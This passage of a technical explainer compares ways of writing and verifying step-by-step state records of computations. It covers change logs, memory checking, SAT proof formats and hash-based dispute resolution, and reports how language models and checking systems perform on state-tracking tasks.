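|---|---|
| Swap 1 | BACDE |
| Swap 2 | AECDB |
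| Swap 3 | ABDCE |
| Swap 4 | EBCDA |
| Swaps 1–2 | BECDA |
| Swaps 3–4 | EBDCA |
| Swaps 1–4 | AEDCB |

To check the last row, the verifier reads EBDCA as an instruction to take the fifth, second, fourth, third and first cups. Applied to BECDA, this gives AEDCB. The verifier checks each of the other products in a similar way, reading only three entries each time. A list of n moves leads to n − 1 products, or about 2n entries including the moves. All the tests can run at the same time and feed into one AND gate, as before. The soundness proof goes up the tree level by level.

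The entries describe the effects of swaps, not states. EBDCA, for example, describes the effect of the last two swaps, and the cups are never in that order during the computation. A reader has to combine several entries to find the order after some step in the middle, but never more than about log n.

An error also spreads less in a tree. In the run of 43,687 events from *Learning to Read Events*, one misreading made every later state wrong. The same misreading in a tree would affect at most 16 products, one on each level above it.

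The main advantage is faster writing. Products on the same level don't depend on each other, so a system that can write a whole level at once needs only about log n rounds, just as the balanced tree of gates in an NC1 circuit has logarithmic depth. Combining five elements per entry instead of two reduces the rounds for a million moves from twenty to nine and the number of products to about 250,000, but each test needs a much larger table.

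An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, so it would still need a pass for every product. A diffusion model could write level by level if its number of rounds grew with log n.

*Looped* transformers, which repeat their layers, also do many rounds of parallel work. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained such models to add as many as 32 three-digit numbers without a chain of thought. On sums of 32 numbers, a single-layer model got none right when it ran its layer once and 99.6% right when it ran it twelve times. A model with twelve separate layers got them all right. But a looped model keeps its partial results in internal vectors, so it would have to write them out as text before a separate verifier could compare them.

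Tree-shaped records also require that the combined effect of many moves has a short description. For the cups, one row of five letters is enough. For a running total, the effect of a stretch is a single number. For the account that can never go below zero, it is two numbers. For example, depositing 50, withdrawing 80 and then depositing 20 has the effect "subtract 10, but end with at least 20", whatever the starting balance. Two rules of this form always combine into another rule of the same form.

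For a machine with few states, an entry can list where each possible starting state leads. But a program with ten 32-bit variables has 2^320 possible starting states, and if its branches depend on their values, the effect of a thousand steps may have no description much shorter than the full list.

The tree that Krebs and colleagues use for regular languages avoids these long descriptions because each entry contains just two states from one run. But the generator needs the state at the start of each stretch, and in general it can get that state only by running the computation in order.

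## How long each written state must be

The length of a state record is roughly the number of written states times the length of one state. For n steps, a spacing of k and states of s tokens each, this comes to

(n / k) × s tokens.

*Reasoning about Reasoning* derives a bound of the same form for a simplified language model that can pass only a fixed amount of information from one part of a text to another. To simulate a Turing machine that takes t steps and uses s cells of tape, this model needs at most about t × s tokens (or t × n, if the input length n is greater than s). The number of steps depends on the machine. A machine can decide whether a list of n bits contains more 1s than 0s by pairing 1s with 0s. With a single reading head that goes back and forth for each pair, it takes about n² steps, which gives a bound of about n³ tokens. With two heads, it takes about n steps, which lowers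 the bound to about n² tokens.

### Three budgets

The token counts in this table are estimates, based on one token for every two characters of chess notation and one token for each small number and each separator.

| Record | Written states | One state | Tokens per state | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess game, 80 moves | 80 | One FEN entry | 28 | 2,200 |
| Program, 1,000 steps | 1,000 | Line number and 20 variables | 42 | 42,000 |
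| Ledger, 1,000 lines | 1,000 | One balance | 5 | 5,000 |

The chess game has 80 moves, 40 by each player. The FEN entry for the starting position has 56 characters, and the estimate uses an average of 55 per entry for the whole game. The list of moves, at about five characters per move, is less than a tenth as long as the FEN entries combined.

A state that needs more detail can make the record much longer. If each chess entry also listed every position so far, to settle draws by repetition, the 80 entries would contain 3,240 positions and about 90,000 tokens. The generator can use far fewer tokens by pointing to the three entries where a position occurred.

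The ledger is short because its state is a single balance, such as 48210.75. If it covered 50 accounts and listed all 50 balances after every line, it would need about 250,000 tokens.

### Recording only the changes

Most steps change only a small part of the state, so a generator can save space by recording only what changed. For the program, an entry such as `17: x = 5` takes about six tokens, and the whole record takes about 6,000 instead of 42,000. The number of variables then hardly affects the record's length. In the ledger with 50 accounts, a transfer changes two balances, and recording them takes about 16 tokens instead of 250.

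Recording only the changes saves space but is not always useful. A chess move such as e2–e4 is already a change, so a change-only record of a game would mostly repeat the input. It would help only if it also named the piece that moved.

Language models can compute from such records, at least in theory. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) studies programs for the Word RAM, an idealised computer that can read or write any memory cell in one step. For each change to a cell, the transformer writes an entry containing a marker, then the cell's address and new value in binary. To read a cell, it uses one attention step to find the latest entry with that address and another to retrieve the value.

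A Turing machine has to move its head along the tape to reach a cell, so it may need about t² steps to imitate t steps of a Word RAM. A chain of thought that imitates the Turing machine has the same slowdown. Sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps on a Word RAM, but up to about ten million on a Turing machine. The direct method of Li, Svete and colleagues needs only about t log t tokens, or about t (log t)² if the program multiplies or divides, because the transformer has to split each of these operations into many smaller steps.

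With a fixed vocabulary, any method that writes every value in full needs at least on the order of t log t tokens, because a w-bit number takes at least about w tokens. In a 1,000-step program with ten-bit numbers, one entry takes 23 tokens. Each step writes at least two entries, one for the changed variable and one for the current line, so the record has about 46,000 tokens. That is slightly more than the estimate for the full table, because the entries are in binary, but the total would less than double if the program had a million variables.

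The vectors in this transformer must get longer as the text gets longer. To use fixed-length vectors, Li, Svete and colleagues need either a recurrent layer or a chain of thought that contains vectors as well as tokens. They leave open whether an ordinary transformer with fixed-length vectors could match the result.

### Finding the last write

Change-only records are harder to check. Consider this program:

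```
1  a = 3
2  b = 5
3  a = 7
4  c = 2
5  b = a + 1
```

The correct changes are a = 3, b = 5, a = 7, c = 2 and b = 8. Suppose a false record ends with b = 4 instead. This would be right if a were still 3, as line 1 set it. To reject the record, the verifier has to find line 3 and check that line 4 does not change a again. In a long record, the last write to a could be hundreds of lines back.

As with any overwritten variable, the check is no longer local, but a constant-depth circuit can still do it. For 1,000 lines, the check compares about 500,000 pairs of lines. A verifier that reads only a few entries at a time needs more help from the generator.

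One remedy is to add pointers. Line 5 could include a pointer to line 3 as the source of its value of a, and the verifier would then look only at that line. Each write also lists the previous and next writes to the same variable, because a false record could point to line 1 instead.

| Line | Change | Previous write | Next write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a = 3 | start | 3 |
| 2 | b = 5 | start | 5 |
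| 3 | a = 7 | 1 | none |
| 4 | c = 2 | start | none |
| 5 | b = 8, using a from line 3 | 2 | none |

The start entry for each variable gives its initial value and its first write. The verifier then makes two kinds of test:

1. For every write, the entry it lists as the previous write comes earlier, concerns the same variable, and lists this write as the next one.
2. For every value that a line uses, the write it came from is earlier, and the next write to that variable does not come before the line.

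If line 5 points to line 1, the second test fails, because line 1 lists a next write at line 3. A forger could change that entry to "none", but then line 3 fails the first test. Every write needs an earlier entry that points to it, and each entry can point to only one write. The chain for a variable must therefore run from the start entry to the first write, then to the second, and so on, without skipping any.

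Each test reads only two or three entries, although they may be far apart. The main drawback is that the next write is still unknown when the generator produces an entry, so a language model would have to add the pointers to the next writes in a separate list at the end.

Another remedy is to write a full snapshot from time to time. To check a snapshot, the verifier takes the one before it, applies the changes in between, and compares the result. It never has to search back past the previous snapshot, and it can check each block between snapshots independently.

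A snapshot of the 20 variables takes about 42 tokens and a change takes about six. With a snapshot every seven lines, the snapshots and the changes each take about 6,000 tokens, for a total of 12,000. Similarly, if a larger state's snapshot is 1,000 times as long as a change, one snapshot every 1,000 steps doubles the length of the record compared with writing only the changes. This is why the total number of tokens stays proportional to the number of steps when Brösamle and Eckstein's models write summaries.

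### Checking memory with two lists

Manuel Blum and colleagues introduced another method in 1991, for a checker that has little memory of its own and uses a large, untrusted memory. Clarke, Gassend and colleagues later made the method secure against deliberate attacks in *Offline Integrity Checking of Untrusted Storage*, where they describe the memory as a bag of items. To read a variable, the checker takes out the item with the variable's current value and puts it back with a new time stamp. To write, it takes out the old item and puts in a new one. At the end, it takes out everything left in the bag.

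For the variable a in the program above, with a starting value of 0, the record looks like this:

| Line | Taken out | Put in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | – | a = 0, time 0 |
| 1 | a = 0, time 0 | a = 3, time 1 |
| 3 | a = 3, time 1 | a = 7, time 3 |
| 5 | a = 7, time 3 | a = 7, time 5 |
| End | a = 7, time 5 | – |

The two columns contain the same four items. If line 5 uses the old value, it takes out "a = 3, time 1" a second time, and the columns no longer match, whatever the last row contains.

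The verifier checks each row against its instruction and confirms that the item taken out has an earlier time stamp than the row. The only test that involves more than one row is whether the two columns contain the same items, in any order.

The time stamps prevent a record from using a value before it exists. Suppose the variable a starts at 0, line 1 reads it, and line 2 sets it to 7. In a false record, line 1 reads 7, so it takes out a 7 and puts it back. Line 2 takes out the 0 and puts in a 7, and the final row takes out a 7. Without time stamps, both columns contain one 0 and two 7s, so the record passes.

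Clarke and colleagues compare the columns with a hash that does not depend on the order of the items. The checker turns every item into a number and combines the numbers in each column into one, for example by multiplying them and keeping the remainder after division by a large prime. It therefore needs to store only two numbers and a clock, however long the record is.

A fixed-depth verifier can also compare the columns without hashes. No item is put in twice, because the time stamps differ, and both columns have the same length. So the verifier only needs to check that every item put in also appears among those taken out. An AC0 circuit can do this with one OR gate per item and a final AND.

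*The Power of Distributed Verifiers in Interactive Proofs* (2018) uses this approach for records of whole programs. The entry for each step contains the program's small internal state, an address, a value and a time. An entry's length grows only with the logarithm of the input size, even if the memory is much larger. Separate computers check different steps and then compare the items read with the items written.

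The method finds errors only at the end, and a mismatch does not show which line is wrong. A checker can use a tree of hashes to check every read immediately, but each read then requires extra work that grows with the logarithm of the memory size. *Memory Checking Requires Logarithmic Overhead* (Boyle, Komargodski and Vafa) proves that roughly this much extra work is unavoidable.

### File sizes in SAT solving

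SAT solvers have produced very long change-only records for years. A SAT solver is a program that takes a list of *clauses*, each of which requires at least one of several statements to be true, and looks for a way to satisfy them all. If there is none, the solver can prove this by deriving new clauses until it reaches the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a small example with four clauses: (1) x or y, (2) x or not y, (3) not x or y, and (4) not x or not y. The solver derives clause 5, which is just x, from clauses 1 and 2. If x is true, clause 3 forces y to be true, which makes clause 4 false, so the solver can derive the empty clause.

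The state here is the set of all clauses so far, and each step adds one. A derived clause never changes, unlike a variable, so a pointer to an old clause cannot go out of date.

A proof format can contain the derived clauses, the numbers of the clauses they came from, or both. Van Gelder (2012), in *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations*, measured the difference. These are his results for a benchmark called fifo8-400, which took 2,737 seconds to solve:

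| Each step gives | For clause 5 | Proof length | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause and sources | x, from 1 and 2 | 9.1 billion literals | 397 s |
| Sources only | 1 and 2 | 16 million numbers | 16 s |
| Clause only | x | 87 million literals | 2,553 s |

(A literal is a variable or its negation. The clause-only format also leaves out many minor steps.)

If the proof lists both each clause and its sources, the checker can confirm each step separately. It needs only a fixed number of counters, and the proof can stay on disk. If the proof lists only the sources, the checker has to work out every clause and keep it for later steps. This was the fastest method, but it fails when the clauses no longer fit in memory. If the proof lists only the clauses, the checker has to search for each derivation.

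Van Gelder's checker verified one proof of 1,611 GB on a computer with 16 GB of memory. It used 166 minutes of processor time, but the run took six days because disk access was slow. The proof began as a clause-only file of about 51 MB, which another program expanded by searching for the missing derivations. A version of the original file that also listed the sources was about eight times as long, at 434 MB, but it expanded to only 27 GB, about one-sixtieth the size of the other expanded proof.

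Expanding the files for all 12 benchmarks in this comparison took 44 minutes of processor time with sources and 2,735 minutes without them. One of the expansions without sources ran out of memory.

*Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) describes the LRAT format, which stores each clause with hints that list the earlier clauses in the order the checker should use them, so it does not have to search. According to *A Flexible Proof Format for SAT Solver-Elaborator Communication* (2021), checking a proof in DRAT, a standard format without hints, typically takes about twice as long as solving the problem. Checking an LRAT proof takes negligible time by comparison.

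Solvers originally left out the hints because they were hard to produce, and a separate program had to add them afterwards. In *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023) extended a leading solver to write them directly. The solver can record the sources of each clause when it derives that clause, so no program has to search for them later.

LRAT proofs can also include instructions to delete clauses once no later step uses them. A checker can then read the proof as a stream and keep only the current clauses in memory. Lammich built a formally verified checker of this kind that uses about as much memory as the solver. *Happy Ending* (2024), a computer-assisted proof about points in the plane, sent the solver's output straight to a verified checker while the solver was still running, so there was no need to store the full solver proof.

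### Hashed states

Some states, such as the entire memory of a computer, are too long to write even occasionally. The generator can instead write a *hash* of each state, a short string computed from the whole state. A hash function is *collision-resistant* if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash.

Replacing each state with its hash saves no space when the states are small. A 256-bit hash takes 64 hexadecimal characters, which is longer than an average FEN entry for a chess position. The verifier also cannot apply a move to a hash, so a list of hashes alone does not show that any step is correct. Someone must still reveal the states that the verifier wants to check.

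If two parties have run the same computation and disagree about the result, a referee can find out who is wrong by looking at a single step. Nehab and Teixeira (2022), in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments*, set out the procedure, which comes from Ran Canetti and colleagues. For 1,000,000 steps, it works like this:

1. Both parties send the hash of their final state. If the hashes match, there is no dispute.
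2. Otherwise, the referee asks both for the hash of the state after step 500,000.
3. If these hashes match, the referee continues with the second half of the computation, and otherwise with the first half. It asks for the hash in the middle of that half, and so on.
4. After about 20 rounds, a single step remains. The parties agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
5. One party reveals the state before the step. The referee checks it against the agreed hash, applies the update rule once, and compares the hash of the result with the two claims.

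Twenty rounds are enough because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. With 256-bit hashes, the two parties send about 1,300 bytes during the search. If each party sends 100 hashes per round instead of one, three rounds are enough.

In the last step, the party can avoid revealing the whole state by arranging the hashes in a *Merkle tree*, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top one covers the entire state. For a memory of a billion cells, about 30 hashes then prove what a particular cell contains. The referee's work grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the memory size.

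An honest party always wins if the hash function is collision resistant. It agreed to the hash before the disputed step, so that hash is the true state's, and applying the rule to that state gives the honest party's next state. Without collision resistance, a dishonest party could reveal a false state with the same hash. The method also needs at least one honest party. If both send the same wrong answer, the referee accepts it, and if they send different wrong answers, the referee may still accept one of them.

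Both parties must also be able to produce the hash for any step the referee chooses. They can store all the states, or store some and recompute the rest. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much storage and recomputation this takes for neural network training, where one state contains all of a model's weights. If a party stores 20 states at each level of the search, it has to repeat less than 6% of the training. For a model with eight billion weights, this takes a few hundred gigabytes. Storing 100 states at each level reduces the repeated work to below 1.1% but takes a few terabytes.

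Honest parties must also get exactly the same results. This is a problem for neural networks, because different chips may add rounded numbers in different orders and get slightly different sums. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every chip do these operations in the same order. It made training and running a model with about one billion weights roughly 60% slower.

With only one party, the verifier can check some steps at random. *SciCheck* (2026) does this for training runs, which it divides into segments. The verifier randomly picks segments to repeat only after the researcher has published a hash that fixes all the stored states. If 10% of the segments are false, 20 random checks find at least one of them about 88% of the time. If only one segment in 1,000 is false, the chance is about 2%.

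Another method for a single generator leaves out the states entirely. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) presents a program that checks whether a hardware or software design has a certain property. The program's intermediate results are logical functions that can be enormous, so it sends the verifier only the list of operations it performed. The verifier then asks questions about the results. To make errors easy to detect, both sides translate the logical functions into polynomials. For example, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which has the right value when x and y are 0 or 1 and is also defined for other numbers. If the program made a false claim, the verifier will almost certainly detect it from the program's answers at randomly chosen numbers.

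In every test by Czerner and colleagues, the chance of missing an error was below one in three million. The verifier took at most 3.6 seconds, while the program had up to 15 minutes to answer its queries. Solving took on average about six times as long as with NuSMV, an established program for the same task.

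## How well language models write and check state records

A language model that works with state records may have to read a single event, such as "Alice and Carol swapped rooms", compose a series of events into a state, and judge a record that another system wrote. Recent tests show that a model can be nearly perfect at reading single events and still fail at composing them.

### Reading one event and composing two

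In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, Jeonghoon Lee tested reading events separately from composing them. Each event rearranged five items, and the model had to give the order after the last event in a list. A list with one event only requires the model to read it, while a list with two also requires the model to combine them.

Without visible reasoning, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters answered 296 of 299 one-event inputs correctly, but only 2 of 299 two-event inputs. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters answered 3 of 100 two-event inputs correctly and usually repeated the latest event as if it were the new state. Guessing among the 120 orders would give two or three correct answers in 299 and about one in 100.

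The larger model got 96 of 100 right when it wrote intermediate steps first. The Qwen model probably failed earlier because its training hadn't taught it to follow the elements without writing. Lack of depth can't explain the failure, since the four-layer models that He and colleagues trained could follow about 30 elements in one pass.

With intermediate steps, the model also did well on longer lists, up to a point:

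| Events | Inputs tested | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 96 |
| 4 | 100 | 99 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 50 | 50 |
| 32 | 50 | 50 |
| 64 | 25 | 23 |
| 128 | 8 | 6 |
| 256 | 4 | 1 |

For lists of 64 or more events, the last column counts records in which every state was right. At 64 events, the final state was right in 24 of 25 cases, so at least one record contained a wrong state but still ended with the right one. The model wrote about 230 to 250 tokens per event on lists of 8 to 32 events, and it never ran out of space.

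The samples at the bottom of the table are very small. If the error rate per event stayed the same as at 64 events, about 72% of records with 256 events would be flawless, and a sample of four would still contain at most one flawless record about 7% of the time.

### A thousand room swaps

Lee also gave ten models a version of the cup problem in prose. Each document, written in Korean, puts five people in five rooms and then lists swaps, one per line. The model has to say where everyone ends up, without running code. There were five documents at each length. These are the results for 1,000 swaps:

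| Model | Reasoning setting | Documents fully right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | adaptive | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | adaptive | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | high | 4 of 5 |
| Gemini 4 | high | 4 of 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | extra high | 1 of 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | high | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | high | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | on | 0 of 5 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | on | 0 of 5 |

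One of the five documents ends in the same state it started in, so a model that answered "nobody moved" every time would score one out of five. Nemotron scored zero because it reached its limit of 32,768 output tokens on every document before giving an answer, so its score is little evidence of how well it can track state. Even a perfect score on five documents is weak evidence, because a model that solves only 55% of such documents would get all five right about one time in twenty.

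The successful models wrote a lot before answering. Sonnet 5.5 used a median of 3,092 reasoning tokens for 100 swaps, 9,037 for 300 and 27,661 for 1,000, or about 30 tokens per swap. GPT-6.1 Sol used 2,389, 8,169 and 15,534 for the same lengths. In theory, a model that follows the swaps one by one should produce reasoning that grows roughly in proportion to the number of swaps, as it did here.

### Letting a program do the composing

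In a second set of runs, Lee cut each document into chunks of 50 lines and asked the model only to list the pair that swapped in each line. An ordinary program then applied the swaps in order. All seven models tested this way at every length solved every document. They included Terra, Luna, Qwen and Nemotron, which had solved none of the long documents alone. These four could read a thousand swaps without a mistake, so misreading did not cause their earlier failures.

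Extraction was also faster and cheaper for the models that could do both:

| Model, 1,000 swaps | Median time alone | Median time with extraction | Mean cost alone | Mean cost with extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 136.1 s | 10.4 s | $0.333 | $0.148 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 313.5 s | 28.0 s | $0.203 | $0.114 |

Much of the speed came from processing the chunks in parallel. Processing them one after another would have taken about 83 seconds for Sonnet and 151 for Sol. The costs are calculated from token counts at fixed prices.

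A pattern-matching script that used no language model solved all 15 of the same documents in the test, taking about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. The task therefore doesn't need a language model, but the experiment still shows where the models fail.

When a program does the composing, every step of the record follows from the one before, and only the model's reading can be wrong. One misreading is enough to make the answer wrong. Two models with four billion parameters each got three of the five long documents right. One model misread one swap in 4,950, and the other misread two in 5,000. Each wrong answer came from one misread pair.

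The misreading of event 278, which left 43,410 later states wrong, occurred in another version of this method. Lee trained a small classifier to recognise events from the internal activity of the 0.8-billion-parameter model, without changing the model itself. In the first test, the classifier identified every event correctly in 299 inputs of 43,687 events each. When the test was repeated on a new machine, the misreading of event 278 was the only mistake in 299 inputs, or about 13 million events. A third test, with 473 inputs, also had one failure.

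### Scores on StateBench

StateBench, the benchmark that accompanies the four-level hierarchy of variable updates, has test items with 8 to 64,000 assignments. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all did well on the first two levels, where each line gives a variable an explicit value. On the third and fourth levels, their accuracy fell to chance as inputs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

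Lee drew separate items from the benchmark's public data, 30 for each row below. The models could write at most 16,384 tokens and used their provider's default reasoning effort.

| Model | Level | Input tokens | Alone | Ran out of tokens | With extraction | Writing a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | third | 32,000 | 17 | 13 | 29 | 30 |
| Opus 5.5 | fourth | 32,000 | 4 | 24 | 30 | 30 |
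| GPT-6 Sol | third | 32,000 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Sol | fourth | 32,000 | 0 | 4 | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-6 Luna | third | 16,000 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | fourth | 16,000 | 2 | 0 | 29 | 24 |

On the third level, Opus was right on all 17 items it finished, so its score mainly reflects the token limit. Sol and Luna usually finished but still gave wrong answers. With four times as many tokens and high effort, they got one to four of the 30 items right. As with the room swaps, nearly all the errors disappeared when the models only read the assignments and a program applied them.

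Models without a chain of thought did worse. Two open models with seven billion parameters, choosing among five possible final states, scored about 90% on the second level but did no better than chance on the fourth at any length. Models also did much better when the assignments were worded like those in an existing long-context test than when the same assignments described spreadsheet cells, so a low score can partly reflect difficulty understanding the wording.

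Small models trained directly on the benchmark fit the theory better. Transformers did not fully learn the fourth level even at the training lengths of up to 256 assignments. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a fixed-size memory after each token, learned all four levels at those lengths. It stayed accurate up to 64,000 assignments on the first three levels.

### From errors per step to errors per record

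If a generator gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that it gets all 1,000 steps right is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. The chance rises to 90% at 99.99% accuracy per step and to 99% at 99.999%.

A longer record makes a verifier more likely to reject correct work, but no more likely to miss a single false step. If the verifier overlooks 0.1% of false steps, that rate is the chance of missing the one false step in a record, whether the record has ten steps or a thousand. If it also wrongly rejects 0.1% of good steps, a correct record of 1,000 steps passes only 37% of the time.

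If this generator writes 1,000 records of 1,000 steps each, about 368 are correct, and this verifier accepts about 135 of those. Another 368 contain exactly one mistake, after which every step follows correctly from the wrong state. The chance that one of these passes is 0.1% times 37%, so the verifier accepts about 0.14 of them on average. Records with more mistakes almost never pass. Only about one accepted record in a thousand is wrong, but the verifier rejects nearly two-thirds of the correct records.

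Checking every rejected step a second time mostly solves this. If the verifier rejects a step only when the step fails both checks, and the checks are independent, the verifier wrongly rejects one good step in a million and accepts 99.9% of correct records. Its chance of missing a false step doubles to 0.2%.

All of this assumes that errors are independent, which is often false. One reason is that errors become more likely as the text gets longer. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) studied puzzles in which a model had to find a series of swaps leading from one arrangement to another. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78% of the puzzles that needed ten swaps and 34% of those that needed 30. From overall accuracy, they estimated an error rate of 2% per step plus 0.1 percentage points for each step already taken, though part of the difficulty was finding the swaps. Models now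 track far longer lists, but if their error rates also grow with length, accuracy on short records overstates accuracy on long ones.

Errors also depended on position in Lee's tests. One classifier failed on 30 of 299 inputs, mostly near the end. After more training on late positions, its errors there fell from 30 to 2 in about 510,000 events.

Guo and colleagues also found that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. For a given average error rate, this clustering leaves more records error-free. If errors average one per thousand steps but come in bursts of ten, a typical record has a 90% chance of having no errors.

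The most dangerous dependence is between the generator and the verifier. If the same model does both jobs and misreads a line while writing, it may misread the line again while checking. It is then much more likely to miss its own errors than errors planted at random. Such misreadings don't always come with low confidence. In Lee's runs, a rule that flagged low-confidence readings caught 24 of 25 errors but missed the last because the classifier had assigned it high confidence.

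### Three systems that check explicit states

Three systems from 2026 turn a model's reasoning into explicit states and check those states. They cover more kinds of problems than swaps and assignments, and most of their steps have no simple lookup table.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) represents a solution as a small program whose state is a set of variables with their values. Each step lists the earlier claims it uses and is a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or the conclusion. An ordinary program repeats the calculations, tests any constraint that has a formula, and checks that no step relies on a later one. If it calculates x = 42 where the record has x = 35, it reports that step. A language model judges the deductions and any constraints written in plain words.

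On school maths problems, VeryTrace accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the sound ones. When VeryTrace rejected a solution, the model that wrote it received the error report and could try again, up to five times. With Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking, these retries raised accuracy from 60% to 89% on 300 robot navigation tasks, and raised the score on the 2025 AIME from 25 to 27 out of 30.

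Zhong and colleagues also replaced the mechanical checks with a language model's judgement. Accuracy fell from 82% to 77% on the largest navigation maps and from 90% to 83% on the AIME, but rose by one point on the smallest maps. The mechanical checks helped more when plans were longer, where a small error rate per step lowers accuracy the most.

*Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) uses states made of ordinary sentences. Each state lists what has been established so far, and its first entry is the answer, which is initially marked unknown. Every change from one state to the next needs a citation, a computation, or a fact given in the problem as its reason. For example, going from 2x + 3 = 7 to x = 2 is a computation. Before a step can divide by a quantity that could be zero, the state must include the claim that the quantity is not zero, with its own reason. Language models check the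 steps, using a different prompt for each kind of reason, and Theoria certifies an answer only if every step passes.

Saldivar and Slivinski tested Theoria on 185 expert-level questions from a cleaned-up version of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. The model that proposed the answers got 155 right. Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 matched the answer key, and declined to certify 58 correct answers. On 65 graduate-level science questions, it certified 34 answers, one of them wrong, and declined to certify 26 correct ones.

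The third system, *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), checks a model while it is still reasoning. At regular intervals, it starts a second copy of the model on the text so far and prompts it for the current state, such as the moves made in a maze, while the first copy keeps writing. When the model calls an external tool, a program reads the state directly from the call. Code then tests the state against the rules of the task. If the code finds a violation, the model goes back to that point and continues with the error message in its context.

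| System | Test data | Wrong work accepted | Right work rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeryTrace | School maths solutions | 9.7% | 11.4% |
| Theoria | 185 expert questions | 8 of 30 | 58 of 155 |
| interwhen | Two rules in 114 phone-support tasks | none | none |

These rates are not comparable. The questions for Theoria were far harder, its counts refer to the answers the model first proposed, and it could revise an answer before certifying it. For interwhen, a program can decide the tested rules completely from the log.

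Checks are also limited by the quality of their rules, even when enforcement is perfect. In the phone-support tasks, Bhat and colleagues generated their checks from a written policy that let an agent add at most 2 GB of data to a customer's plan, but the tasks required exactly 2 GB. Checks based on the policy alone raised the success rate of a Qwen3 model from 32% to 42%. Adding rules inferred from a few earlier runs raised it to 71%, and checking for the actions that each request called for raised it to 88%.

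### Errors in turning prose into states

All three systems check a translation of the model's reasoning, so an error in the translation can hide an error in the reasoning. For example, if a plan enters a forbidden square, a translator that sees the plan may leave out the rule against entering that square, and the plan then passes every remaining check.

To prevent this, VeryTrace extracts the facts and constraints with a model that is given only the question. A second model, which is also given the reasoning, then writes out the steps. Compared with doing both tasks at once, this raised accuracy from 88% to 95% on the smallest navigation maps, made a difference of one problem on the AIME, and lowered accuracy by about one point on a set of questions about family relationships. Zhong and colleagues also had a language model rate the faithfulness of 400 translations from 1 to 10. The ratings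 hardly distinguished the translations where the verifier reached the right verdict, which averaged 7.72, from those where it did not, which averaged 7.55.

Theoria separately checks the first state against the question, but Saldivar and Slivinski warn that a subtle misreading can still get through. If the first state has "at least" where the question has "at most", each later step may be justified, but for the wrong problem. Translation can also fail more safely, by leaving an answer uncertified. Theoria certified only 7 of 22 organic chemistry answers because the reasoning was hard to express as a series of justified changes.

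Translation errors are rare when the states have a fixed form. Bhat and colleagues compared about 12,000 extracted maze states with the true ones and found 5 wrong and 15 missing. They found no errors in 14,587 tool calls, which a program had read directly, or in 398 values that a small model took from users' messages. When a value is missing, the checks that need it don't run and the model continues.

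State changes are much harder to extract from free prose. Lee trained a four-billion-parameter model to read comments from software issue trackers and predict the new value of a field. A comment such as "moving this to the next release" indicates a change without naming the release. The model was right on 68.8% of 500 comments, compared with 61.0% for a method based on how common each value was. On 100 comments that stated the change explicitly, it was right 92% of the time. At that rate, ten successive predictions would all be right less than half the time, even if a program combined them without error.

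### The same grader with and without states

Saldivar and Slivinski came close to directly testing whether written states help a grader spot errors. They had GPT-5.5 judge 95 machine-generated proofs, each with one planted error, in two ways. In one, it read the whole proof and gave a single verdict. In the other, it judged each step separately, with the states before and after the step written out. It could search the web in both.

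| Planted error | Whole proof | Step by step, with states |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 20 of 32 | 29 of 32 |
| Invented citation | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wrong arithmetic | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Total | 79 of 95 | 90 of 95 |

Most of the gain came from catching hidden premises, as Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted. A wrong number is visible in both prose and state records, but a premise that a proof never mentions is easy to miss in prose. When the states are side by side, it shows up as an unexplained change.

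Besides the states, the second condition split the proof into steps and used specialised prompts, and either change might help by itself. The test included 15 sound proofs, but Saldivar and Slivinski give no false-alarm rate for them, so some of the gain could come from a stricter grader. Theoria had no such advantage on the 185 expert questions, where errors arose naturally. When two models rated their confidence in each answer, each model's 105 highest-rated answers included 97 and 98 correct ones respectively, compared with Theoria's 96. The three methods made different mistakes, and a majority vote among them certified 109 answers, of which 102 were right.

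Bhat and colleagues kept the checking code the same and varied what it checked. When the code tested only final answers, with up to four attempts, a Qwen3 model solved 88.8% of mazes. When it also tested intermediate states, the model solved 97.9%, using about a third more tokens. This comparison measures how much early feedback helps the generator, not how well a grader judges a finished record.

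Neither experiment used the kind of computation that should benefit most according to the complexity argument. To test this directly, one could give the same grader a long list of swaps and a claimed final order, with and without the intermediate orders, and count missed errors and false alarms.

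## What happens when steps are skipped

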